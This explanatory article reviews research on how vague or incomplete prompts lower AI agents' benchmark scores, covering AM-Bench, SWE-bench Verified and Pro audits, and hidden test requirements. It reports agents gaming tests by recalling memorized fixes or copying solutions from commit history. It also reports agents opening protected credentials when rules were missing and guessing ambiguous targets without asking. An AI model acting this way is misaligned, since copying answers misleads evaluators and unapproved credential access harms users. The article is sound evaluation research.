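| Benchmark | Full question | One kind of detail removed | All three kinds removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.75 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.28 |
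| ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 | 0.43–0.47 | 0.30 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.24 |

The columns cover slightly different questions, because not every question contained all three kinds of detail.

One question was about the benefits and risks of an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of the tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, which the shorter question allows, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the experiment, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as they had with the full questions, so scores fell mostly because the agents answered a different question from the one the user had in mind.

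The prompts in the last column are closer to a worst case than to ordinary requests. Only 21% of the 176 real first questions lacked more than one kind of information, and the model that wrote the barest versions was told to remove "all the important details". The sample also leaves out questions that worked the first time, which presumably needed less detail. The middle column is a better guide, where scores fall by anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points on a 100-point scale. The falls may be larger than in coding partly because a repository limits what a vague request can mean, while the web has material on every possible reading.

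### A test in which vagueness made little difference

Lovin and Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reached a different conclusion in *From Simple to Impossible* (2025). They asked web-browsing agents to get data from the US government's broadband map. In the exact prompt, they told the agent to go to the site, click the "Download" button, and download the most recent fiber data for Iowa. In the vaguer prompt, they gave the site's home page address and asked for the same data without mentioning the button.

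Six models tried each prompt 25 times. On average they succeeded in 52% of runs with the exact prompt and 46% with the vaguer one. In a regression that allowed for differences between the models, the vaguer prompt lowered success by an estimated 8.6 points (p = 0.214). If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in five. The estimate is higher than the raw gap because it applies to a run with roughly an even chance of success, and wording has less effect on models that nearly always fail. Given the standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 5.

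Some agents' scores fell and others rose, with OpenAI's agent dropping from 80% to 44% and Claude 3.7 climbing from 4% to 20%. Much of this depends on strict grading, which didn't count a run as a complete success if the agent downloaded the file twice or opened it afterwards. Counting those runs as successes would give about 81% for the exact prompt and 87% for the vaguer one.

The experiment shows that agents could usually find a download button by themselves. It shows little about briefer prompts in general, because the two prompts differ by little more than the mention of that button and all 300 runs concern one file on one website. The models, from 2024 and 2025, are also old now.

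Lovin and Wallsten conclude that task complexity matters far more than the precision of the instructions. No agent fully succeeded when they asked for all the fiber data for Iowa or for the yearly change in coverage, although a person could do the first task in 55 seconds.

Their own results suggest that the effects of a complex task and a vague prompt are hard to separate. By "all the fiber data" they meant every past release, but the agents downloaded only the latest one. When the prompt asked for yearly changes and named the dates, the agents retrieved all three years' files in just over half of the runs, but then failed at the analysis. A vague word in the prompt may therefore cause at least part of what looks like a failure on a complex task.

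### Do clearer issue descriptions make tasks easier?

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) also found that the prompt mattered little, this time by comparing different tasks. They tried to predict which of 45,769 coding tasks an agent would solve at least once, using properties of the correct fix, the repository and the issue description. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen solved task above an unsolved one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

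The issue description alone gave an AUC of 0.599, compared with 0.846 for the fix and 0.839 for the repository. Adding the description to the other two raised the AUC only from 0.861 to 0.863. Agents were much more likely to fail when the fix involved many separate edits in a large repository, regardless of how the issue was written.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 8 points that agents lost without the desired behavior, because Al-Haque and Johnson measured language (length, sentence structure, and pronouns with several possible meanings). A short, clear issue can lack the desired behavior and still look easy by these measures. Their result fits better with the finding by Kim and colleagues that style has little effect, and it leaves open how much missing content matters. It also comes from a single model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

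The description had more influence on tasks of medium difficulty. For 70.3% of these, at least one property of the language was among the five properties that most affected the prediction, compared with 26.8% of easy tasks and 6.8% of hard ones. A worse prompt makes no difference to an agent that would fail anyway, and an agent that finds the task easy can often succeed despite one. To measure the effect of brevity, evaluators should therefore choose tasks that the agent can do with a full prompt but doesn't find trivial.

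### Reading a full and brief pair

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks with full prompts and 50 with brief ones, and all 50 are among the 80. It would have failed the other 20 tasks anyway, so they are no evidence of how well it copes with missing details. The share of successes that it kept is

50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%

If every undiscovered detail causes failure, the agent discovered the missing details in 62.5% of the tasks it could do when given them. That share depends on the starting score as well as the 30-point fall. An agent that drops from 40% to 10% also loses 30 points but keeps only a quarter of its successes.

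Lucky guesses make the agent look more resourceful than it is. Let *d* be the share of tasks in which it discovers the missing detail, and *g* its chance of passing when it doesn't. Then

share kept = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *g*

and therefore

*d* = (share kept − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*)

If *g* is one in four, *d* is (0.625 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 50%. The agent found the detail in 40 of the 80 tasks and guessed correctly in 10 of the other 40. The same correction applies if the detail doesn't matter, because the agent then passes without it.

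Hidden requirements have the opposite effect. Suppose that in 20 of the 80 tasks the missing detail is not in the files and no professional would know it. If the agent fails all 20, its 50 successes come from the other 60 tasks, so it found the detail in 83% of those. If it instead guesses correctly one time in four when it can't find the detail, the figure is 67%. The same pair of scores could therefore come from an agent that finds half of the discoverable details or one that finds five-sixths of them.

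Agents' results also vary from run to run, so an agent may succeed with the brief prompt on some tasks it failed with the full one. If 5 of its 50 successes with the brief prompt were on such tasks, it kept only 45 of its 80 successes with the full prompt, or 56%. The totals don't show this, so evaluators need to compare results task by task and run each version several times. Even if the agent had also solved all 50 tasks with the full prompt, the sample is so small that the 62.5% has an uncertainty range of about 52% to 73%.

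DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 85% of its successes in RealSWE (45.9 ÷ 53.9). This ratio doesn't measure how much of the missing information it worked out, because most of the deleted fields had no measurable effect on success and it could often pass without them. The ratio also makes no sense for GDPval, where the score comes from comparing the agent's work with a professional's, not from counting completed tasks. To interpret a pair of scores, an evaluator should record where an agent could find each missing detail, then check the transcripts for whether it looked there.

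## Which missing details do the most damage?

Most of the loss that Kim and colleagues measured on bug fixes came from one missing detail. Comparing kinds of detail more generally requires removing each kind separately from the same task. Huang and colleagues did this in *AM-Bench* with 48 tasks adapted from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench, such as transcribing audio, setting directory permissions and summarizing access logs.

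### Seven prompts for one task

Huang and colleagues divide the information in a prompt into three kinds. The goal is the result the user wants and what counts as finished. Context includes the inputs, the people or objects involved, and practical matters such as how to submit the work. Constraints are rules on what the agent may open, change or do without approval. Each task has a full prompt and six underspecified ones, each with one kind of information ambiguous or missing.

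One task is to count the lines in a text file. The full prompt defines a line, names the submission tool, and specifies a single integer as the answer. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal gives the file's location and some access rules but no task. The grader checks for the same integer in all three versions.

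A program gives each run two marks. Completion is 1 if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps, and 0 otherwise. Compliance is 1 if the agent broke none of the constraints in the full prompt, even if its own prompt left them out. Then

success = completion × compliance

so a run succeeds only if the agent finishes the job and follows every rule.

The experiment paired five models with four harnesses, making 20 combinations, and ran each combination three times on every prompt:

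48 tasks × 7 prompts × 20 combinations × 3 runs = 20,160 runs

### Three different kinds of failure

The table gives averages over the 2,880 runs for each version of the prompt.

| Prompt | Completion | Compliance | Success | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
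| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

When the goal was missing, agents followed the rules but didn't finish the task in 80.0% of runs. Many of these runs were short, and the median run used fewer tokens than with the full prompt. A minority used far more, which raised the mean.

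Ambiguous context increased token use the most. Agents used about 67,000 more tokens than with the full prompt and still finished only about a quarter of the time. They probably used some of the extra tokens searching through irrelevant sources. Huang and colleagues examined this only for GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, on the 27 tasks with complete records. The agent called a tool that offered irrelevant context in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% with the full prompt. It still completed 30 of the 61 runs in which it made such a call.

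Agents whose prompts were missing constraints finished slightly more often than agents with the full prompt, but every run they finished broke at least one rule. A grader that looked only at the finished work would have missed these violations.

For all three kinds of information, success was lower when the detail was missing than when it was ambiguous. This seems to conflict with the signs Pu and colleagues saw that vague wording can be worse than deletion. But an ambiguous goal in *AM-Bench* still narrows the choice somewhat, and an agent that notices a missing detail gains little if it can't get an answer. The agents did seem to notice, since they asked a question in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and in 13.2% when it was ambiguous, but they received no reply.

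### The best model with a full prompt may not be the best with a gap

The models' order changed a great deal. These are their success rates, averaged over the four harnesses:

| Model | Full prompt | Average of the six underspecified prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.8% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0% | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% |

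GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna came first and second with full prompts but fourth and fifth on the underspecified average. The top three were within two points of each other with full prompts, so their order means little. Luna's change relative to GLM-5.3 was much larger than that gap, going from about 14 points ahead with full prompts to 10 points behind on the underspecified average. Models' unanswered questions don't explain this change, because the two GPT models asked less often than the other three.

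The average gives equal weight to six gaps that are unlikely to be equally common, and the best model depends on the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked last with full prompts but had the highest success rate when the goal was missing. When constraints were ambiguous, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once in three attempts in 49.0% of cases, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, which led on the overall average, did so in 38.5%.

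The harness matters too, and its effect depends on the model. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses on underspecified prompts, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot was the best of the 20 model-harness combinations, at 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna in NanoBot was the worst, at 4.9%. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The pairing also mattered with full prompts, where DeepSeek V4 Pro came last largely because it succeeded in only 35.4% of runs in OpenClaw, compared with 68.8% to 81.3% in the other harnesses.

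A leaderboard that uses only full prompts ranks agents by how well they carry out complete instructions, which is what a buyer needs if the agent will receive such instructions. A buyer whose staff write one-line requests should test agents on similar requests, in the harness the staff will use, and run each test several times. Agents in Codex succeeded at least once in three attempts more often than agents in NullClaw (36.1% against 28.1%), but agents in NullClaw succeeded all three times more often (12.1% against 9.7%).

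### Could an agent have followed the missing rules?

The prompts themselves caused some of the damage from missing constraints, which looks like the worst in the experiment at 0.0%. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The full prompt includes a rule against opening protected profiles or validation packets. The description of the tool that fetches the validation packet also includes a warning that it exposes protected credentials and isn't needed.

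The version with missing constraints drops both the prohibition and the warning, and adds the instruction "Before finalization, use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." The tool is now described as providing "the complete validation packet for this task". An agent that opens the packet is following the prompt's suggestion, as a careful person easily might, but the grader fails the agent for breaking a rule it never saw.

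GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the underspecified prompts from written instructions, and Huang and colleagues reviewed the drafts. The instructions allowed the prompts to encourage agents to inspect such material, so the prompts for other tasks may do this too. The 0.0% therefore reflects both a missing rule and a misleading suggestion, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat fairer test of judgment. It still forbids the agent from retrieving "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but describes the validation packet as something used to complete the submission. Across all tasks, agents complied in 46.6% of runs with ambiguous constraints.

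Agents can follow some unstated rules if they can discover them. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with *AM-Bench*, but the result suggests that 0.0% is a poor estimate of how agents handle unstated rules in general. The 98.7% compliance with full prompts may be more useful, because it shows that agents almost always followed the rules when the prompt included them.

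### What would answers have recovered?

An agent that asks what the user wants and then waits has behaved sensibly, but *AM-Bench* counts the run as incomplete. To estimate how much this matters, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question:

estimated success = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked for information or permission and 0 if it didn't, and *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. *F* is the share of successes in the three full-prompt runs of the same task, with the same model and harness. For example, if an agent asked a question and failed, but succeeded in two of the three full-prompt runs, the estimate counts the failed run as two-thirds of a success.

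| Prompt | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answering agents' questions would have helped most when the goal was missing. Estimated success with answers is higher for a missing goal than for an ambiguous one, which fits the idea that an obvious gap does less harm if someone can fill it. Answers would have helped little when constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about rules they had no reason to suspect.

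The estimate assumes that the answer restores everything the prompt left out and that the agent then performs as it did with the full prompt. It also doesn't count any rules the agent broke before asking. These assumptions favor the agents that asked, since a real question might cover only one of several gaps. When Pu and colleagues gave agents a simulated user who answered questions, most models regained only part of the success they had lost. But the estimate adds nothing for runs in which the agent didn't ask, so agents that asked more often could do better than estimated.

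Leaving agents' questions unanswered distorts the comparison of harnesses more than the comparison of models. Agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other harnesses. The estimate that corrects for the missing replies puts NullClaw 6.4 points ahead of Codex instead of 2.3 points behind, but doesn't change the order of the models.

### The time limit and the invented gaps

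Each run had a 300-second limit, and agents with unclear context reached it most often. Excluding the runs that timed out changes each of the seven success rates by at most about three points, so the limit can't explain the large differences between prompts. It may have affected the ranking of models more. DeepSeek V4 Pro timed out in 17.5% of its underspecified runs, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and excluding those runs doesn't show how DeepSeek would have done with more time.

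A harder problem is that the size of each gap was a design choice. Deleting a task's whole purpose is a bigger change than deleting one fact about its data, so we can't conclude that goals in general matter more than context. *AM-Bench* shows what can happen when a gap occurs, but the harm in practice also depends on how often people leave that gap, and few would send a prompt that names a file without asking for anything.

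The three kinds of information also overlap. The full version of the sales task includes a completed example of the summary, with the field names and regional totals, and tells the agent to start by listing its tools. Both context versions make the data source unclear, but they also drop the example and that instruction. Some of the fall attributed to missing context may therefore come from agents that found the right data but didn't know the expected format or procedure.

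### Other experiments put the gaps in a different order

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also kept the task fixed and varied the request. They based 69 tasks in DevOps (releasing and running software) on documented incidents, security flaws or the behavior of real tools. Each task has 32 prompts, one for each combination of four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of certainty about its target, and two levels of potential damage. They tested five combinations of model and harness. They counted a run as a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more.

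Vague targets did the most harm. As the target went from a unique name to a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", safe success fell from 67.9% to 8.6% of the runs in which the agent acted. Making the action less clear lowered it from 50.9% to 29.4%. Potential damage made almost no difference, with safe success at 42.4% for low-impact operations and 43.0% for high-impact ones. Agents often guessed instead of stopping. Even with the vaguest targets, the most cautious combination acted in 36.4% of runs and the least cautious in 81.3%.

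Under Huang and colleagues' definitions, a target is part of the context, so this result reverses their finding that unclear goals did more harm than unclear context. The results probably differ because the prompts retained different information. Ji and colleagues found that agents could often recover from vague wording about the action if the target was unique, while a request with no goal gives an agent much less to work with.

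Pu and colleagues distinguish the inputs an agent needs, such as files, data and tools, from background context, such as jargon or business logic. They removed details from tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and counted a prompt as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The five models solved between 30.6% and 49.0% of the prompts when goals, constraints or inputs were removed, and between 75.0% and 91.7% when only background context was removed.

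The contrast is large, but judging by the percentages for background, it is probably based on only about a dozen prompts. Pu and colleagues also chose half of their MCP-Atlas prompts because every trial run had failed on them, which partly explains the overall size of the fall. They also use "constraint" differently, to cover things like thresholds, filters and methods, such as whether "top customers" means those who spend most or those who order most often. An agent that gets this wrong produces the wrong list, whereas one that breaks an access rule in *AM-Bench* may still produce a perfect list.

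A lower score after a prompt is shortened doesn't prove that the agent needed the deleted words, because some agents do worse even when the prompt loses nothing they need. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shortened instructions for simulated household robots, for example from "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". Human reviewers checked that each short version had the same meaning and was still unambiguous. Task success still fell by 19.65% of its original level, which would reduce a 50% success rate to about 40%. The models included GPT-4o and others of a similar age, so newer ones may be less sensitive.

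How much a missing detail hurts depends more on whether the agent can recover it than on whether it is labelled "goal", "context" or "constraint". For example, an agent can't reliably guess which of three old branches the user means, or that an ordinary-looking file is off limits.

The consequences of a wrong guess matter too, but a success rate doesn't measure them. In *AM-Bench*, a run scores zero whether it stops because it has no goal or finishes after opening protected credentials. The user can see that the first job is unfinished and send another message, but the second may look finished, and the user can't undo the exposure.

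## When does a missing detail make a test unfair?

If a grader requires something that the prompt neither states nor implies, failing isn't evidence that the agent lacks ability. A more skilled agent would have no better chance of meeting the requirement, just as it would be no better at guessing which growth figure a particular manager wants. This is the strongest argument for full prompts. The best evidence for it comes from the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks, where two attempts to remove hidden requirements left many in place.

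### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

SWE-bench builds its tasks from GitHub issues in open-source projects. To fix an issue, someone submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, usually with tests to show that the change works. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but it doesn't see the tests. It has to pass all of them. Some failed before the original fix and passed after it, while others passed both times and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

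A user opens an issue to report a problem, the maintainers ask questions, and they work out a solution as they talk. The tests come afterward and check that particular solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that people wrote this material to work with each other, often over long exchanges, so the description, the code and the tests don't always match.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user notices that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The tests require the function to warn users that the setting is deprecated, meaning that a later version will remove it. The warning must match a particular message, including two version numbers. The developers agreed on that message in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't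 see. An agent that only made the setting work would fail the tests.

### The first attempt to remove unfair tasks

In 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3, once for how underspecified the issue was and once for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 from any one developer on either scale excluded the problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Together with other faults, these ratings ruled out 68.3% of the problems, leaving about 540, of which 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

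Because one objection was enough to remove a problem, the 68.3% figure probably overstates how many were unfair. But GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, as we would expect if many of the removed problems were unfair. The remaining tasks were easier on average, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up only six percentage points in six months. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

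| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a specific implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

Faulty tasks are concentrated among the hard ones because agents can't solve them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But these 82 tasks are still 16.4% of all 500. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

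### Two tasks that skill can't solve

The task pylint-4551 is based on an issue requesting that pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, show type hints. These are notes programmers can add to their code, for example to say that a value should be text. The developer who fixed the issue wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent gives its function another name, or solves the problem without a new function, the test file doesn't load and the agent fails without having its diagrams checked.

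In sympy-18199, the missing information is most of the job. Sympy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* that satisfy

*xⁿ* ≡ *a* (mod *p*)

which means that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a* exactly, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The issue reports this bug and nothing else. The original pull request fixed it together with two other issues, and its tests cover all three. Agents often fixed the reported bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

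Even a careful reader could not discover either requirement. The developers who wrote the original fixes did not have this problem, because one had chosen the function's name and the other knew which three issues the pull request was for.

### When the model remembers what the prompt leaves out

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2, noted that the code it was given predated the change, and decided to include the parameter.

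A Django developer working on the issue at the time could not have looked up that name, because the release that introduced it had not come out. GPT-5.2 knew it from training, which included information from after that time. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of another Django task, produced details of the description and the original fix, including the line numbers of the change.

On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. OpenAI shows GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks, so the model may have guessed or worked out some of the missing details rather than remembered them. Still, a lead of a few points on Verified could come entirely from remembering more of the test.

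Agents are much more likely to fail when tests depend on hidden names they don't remember. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 35 published runs on SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark. Agents failed 80.6% of the time when the tests for a piece of work depended on a name or file path that they were not told and could not infer, compared with 48.4% for similar work without that problem. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents largely intact, but those tests had favored agents that reproduced the original project's names.

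### The second attempt: write the details down

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing information in *SWE-Bench Pro*, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for Verified. They built 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories and published 731 of them. Their writers expanded the original material into fuller descriptions. For one task, they had only the line "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", and wrote an issue that explains what goes wrong, how to reproduce it and what should happen instead.

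They also added a list of requirements, based partly on the tests, and, where needed, an "interface" that lists the functions and classes the tests rely on. One task comes from Open Library, a project that aims to give every book a web page. The agent has to make the site look up a book on Google Books if Amazon has no record of it. The requirements specify a function called `stage_from_google_books`, and the interface gives the file it belongs in, its input (an ISBN) and its output (true or false). That much detail rules out the problem in pylint-4551.

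When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, success rates fell by about two thirds, from 25.9% to 8.4% for GPT-5 and from 22.7% to 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.1. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions for using different names or designs. That probably explains much of it, but the additions also describe behavior that an agent might otherwise get wrong. In the Open Library task, for example, the site should turn to Google Books only if the request includes two particular settings. The experiment doesn't show how many of the extra failures were working solutions that the tests rejected.

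### About 30% of the new tasks were broken too

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review labeled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task, and 249 were labeled as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

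The audit sorts the faults into four groups. Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify. Underspecified prompts leave out behavior that the tests check. Misleading prompts point the agent toward the wrong behavior, and low-coverage tests let incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes another Open Library task in which the instructions call for one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

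### How can a model score 80.3% if 30% of the tasks are broken?

If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 70%. Part of the answer is that low-coverage tests make a task easier. The agents' review found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all the public tasks, and the engineers' review in 9.4%. An agent's score can be written as

score = *S* × *a* + *L* + *H* × *g*

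where *S* is the share of tasks that are sound, *L* the share with low-coverage tests, and *H* the share with other faults. The agent solves a proportion *a* of the sound tasks and a proportion *g* of those with other faults. The formula generously assumes that it passes every task with low-coverage tests. Setting the score to 80.3% gives the value of *g* that a model would need.

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
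|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks (*S*) | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Low-coverage tests (*L*) | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other faults (*H*) | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| *g* needed if the agent solves every sound task | 15% | 20% |
| *g* needed if it solves 95% of them | 31% | 34% |

So the best model must have passed a fair number of tasks with misleading prompts or tests that demanded something unstated. That is plausible. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) identified tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests appear to reject some correct solutions, and the top 30 submissions still solved 31% of these tasks on average.

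An agent can pass such a task by making the same choice as the original developer, which isn't hard if most people would choose the same. It can also pass by remembering the answer. In February, OpenAI found less sign of this in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it added a warning about memorization to the model's Pro score. Some models instead copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to the code. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index because of this copying.

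We can't tell how much each route contributed, partly because OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra argues that any leaderboard should come with that kind of record, including a list of the hidden requirements in its tests.

Even a pass on a sound task may overstate an agent's usefulness. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass Verified's tests. Unlike human contributors, the agents in that study had no chance to respond to feedback.

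### What is "reasonably inferable"?

A prompt can be fair without stating everything. In its July audit, OpenAI counts a prompt as underspecified only if the requirements it omits are "not reasonably inferable". Evaluators can expect an agent to find facts in the files or to know the conventions of the profession, but not to know what only the requester knows.

Reviewers therefore have to look beyond the prompt. OpenAI gave its investigating agents the full repository because nearby code often settles questions the prompt leaves open. Suppose an issue asks for an error when a user chooses an unknown file format. If every similar function in the project raises the same type of error, an agent should notice and use it too. But a test can't fairly require exact wording for the error message unless the project has a pattern for that as well.

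Aggarwal and Hu turn the standard into a thought experiment. Suppose several competent developers, all familiar with the repository, work from the description alone and each come up with a correct fix, without looking at the original one or at the tests. Would the tests accept all of their fixes? Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answer on a four-point scale:

1. The tests check what the description says.
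2. The tests add only what a careful reader would infer.
3. The tests insist on one valid choice among several.
4. The tests check how the original developer wrote the fix.

A task counts as overspecified if both models give it 3 or 4. By this measure, 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of Pro's public tasks are overspecified. One example is django-16667, in which a date picker crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The only fix requested in the issue is to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the result is exactly "0-0-0". A solution that returned the submitted values, as the date picker already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

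The line between a score of 2 and a score of 3 is hard to draw, even in examples written to make it clear. To illustrate a score of 2, Aggarwal and Hu describe a function that rounds 2.5 to 2 when it should give 3. The test also checks that −2.5 becomes −3, which they treat as the only reasonable reading. But always rounding halves upward is also a common convention, and a developer who followed it would get 3 and −2 and fail the test.

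### Where reviewers disagreed

In OpenAI's audit, the engineers labeled 49 more tasks as broken than the agents did. The two reviews overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases and differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers also more often reported several faults in the same task. OpenAI concludes that its agents were conservative and missed some of the additional problems.

The engineers had seen the original fix, which might have affected their judgment of what a developer could infer. Aggarwal and Hu found little sign of this effect in their model judges. Showing the judges the fix changed the verdict on 5 of 138 tasks, about as many as the 6 that changed when the judges were simply run again.

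Audits disagree partly because they use different standards for fairness. Aggarwal and Hu call a test overspecified if it would reject even one reasonable fix, even if most developers would make the choice the test expects. In a validation set, their judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had considered fine, including one that required a fixed list order and another that required an exact error message. Nearly all the top submissions passed these tasks. A reviewer might call them fair if the standard is whether an agent could infer the requirement, but would not if every correct answer had to pass. The judges also couldn't see the repository, so they may have flagged details that existing code would settle.

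To test the verdicts, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed. In pylint-4661, the issue names the standard folder that the program should move its data to, but the original test requires a different one. All 30 top submissions had failed that test but passed the looser version.

Loosening any test lets more solutions pass, including wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. Several of the passing solutions they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of rejected solutions that were correct. If they all were, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

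### Checking a prompt before using it

Under Anthropic's rule, two experts should reach the same verdict on a result. Anthropic also asks whether the experts could pass the task themselves. In one example it gives, a Terminal-Bench task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for it in a particular place. Small flaws like this can lower scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the prompts were ambiguous and the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

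Anthropic also advises evaluators to suspect the task if a frontier model fails it on all of many attempts. Results from Verified support this advice, since Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that no top submission had solved. But evaluators can't use this rule to catch a task like the one with `edit_only`, which a model can pass from memory.

Another suggestion is to write a reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader. This proves that the task is possible, but not that the prompt gives enough information to solve it. Every SWE-bench task has a reference solution, but the person who wrote the one for pylint-4551 knew things that the agent doesn't.

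In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding check when they revised the 731 public tasks. After one engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference solution. They added the correction to the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that at least one person inferred what the tests required, which is stronger evidence than an opinion that someone could, although another competent engineer might still choose differently and fail.

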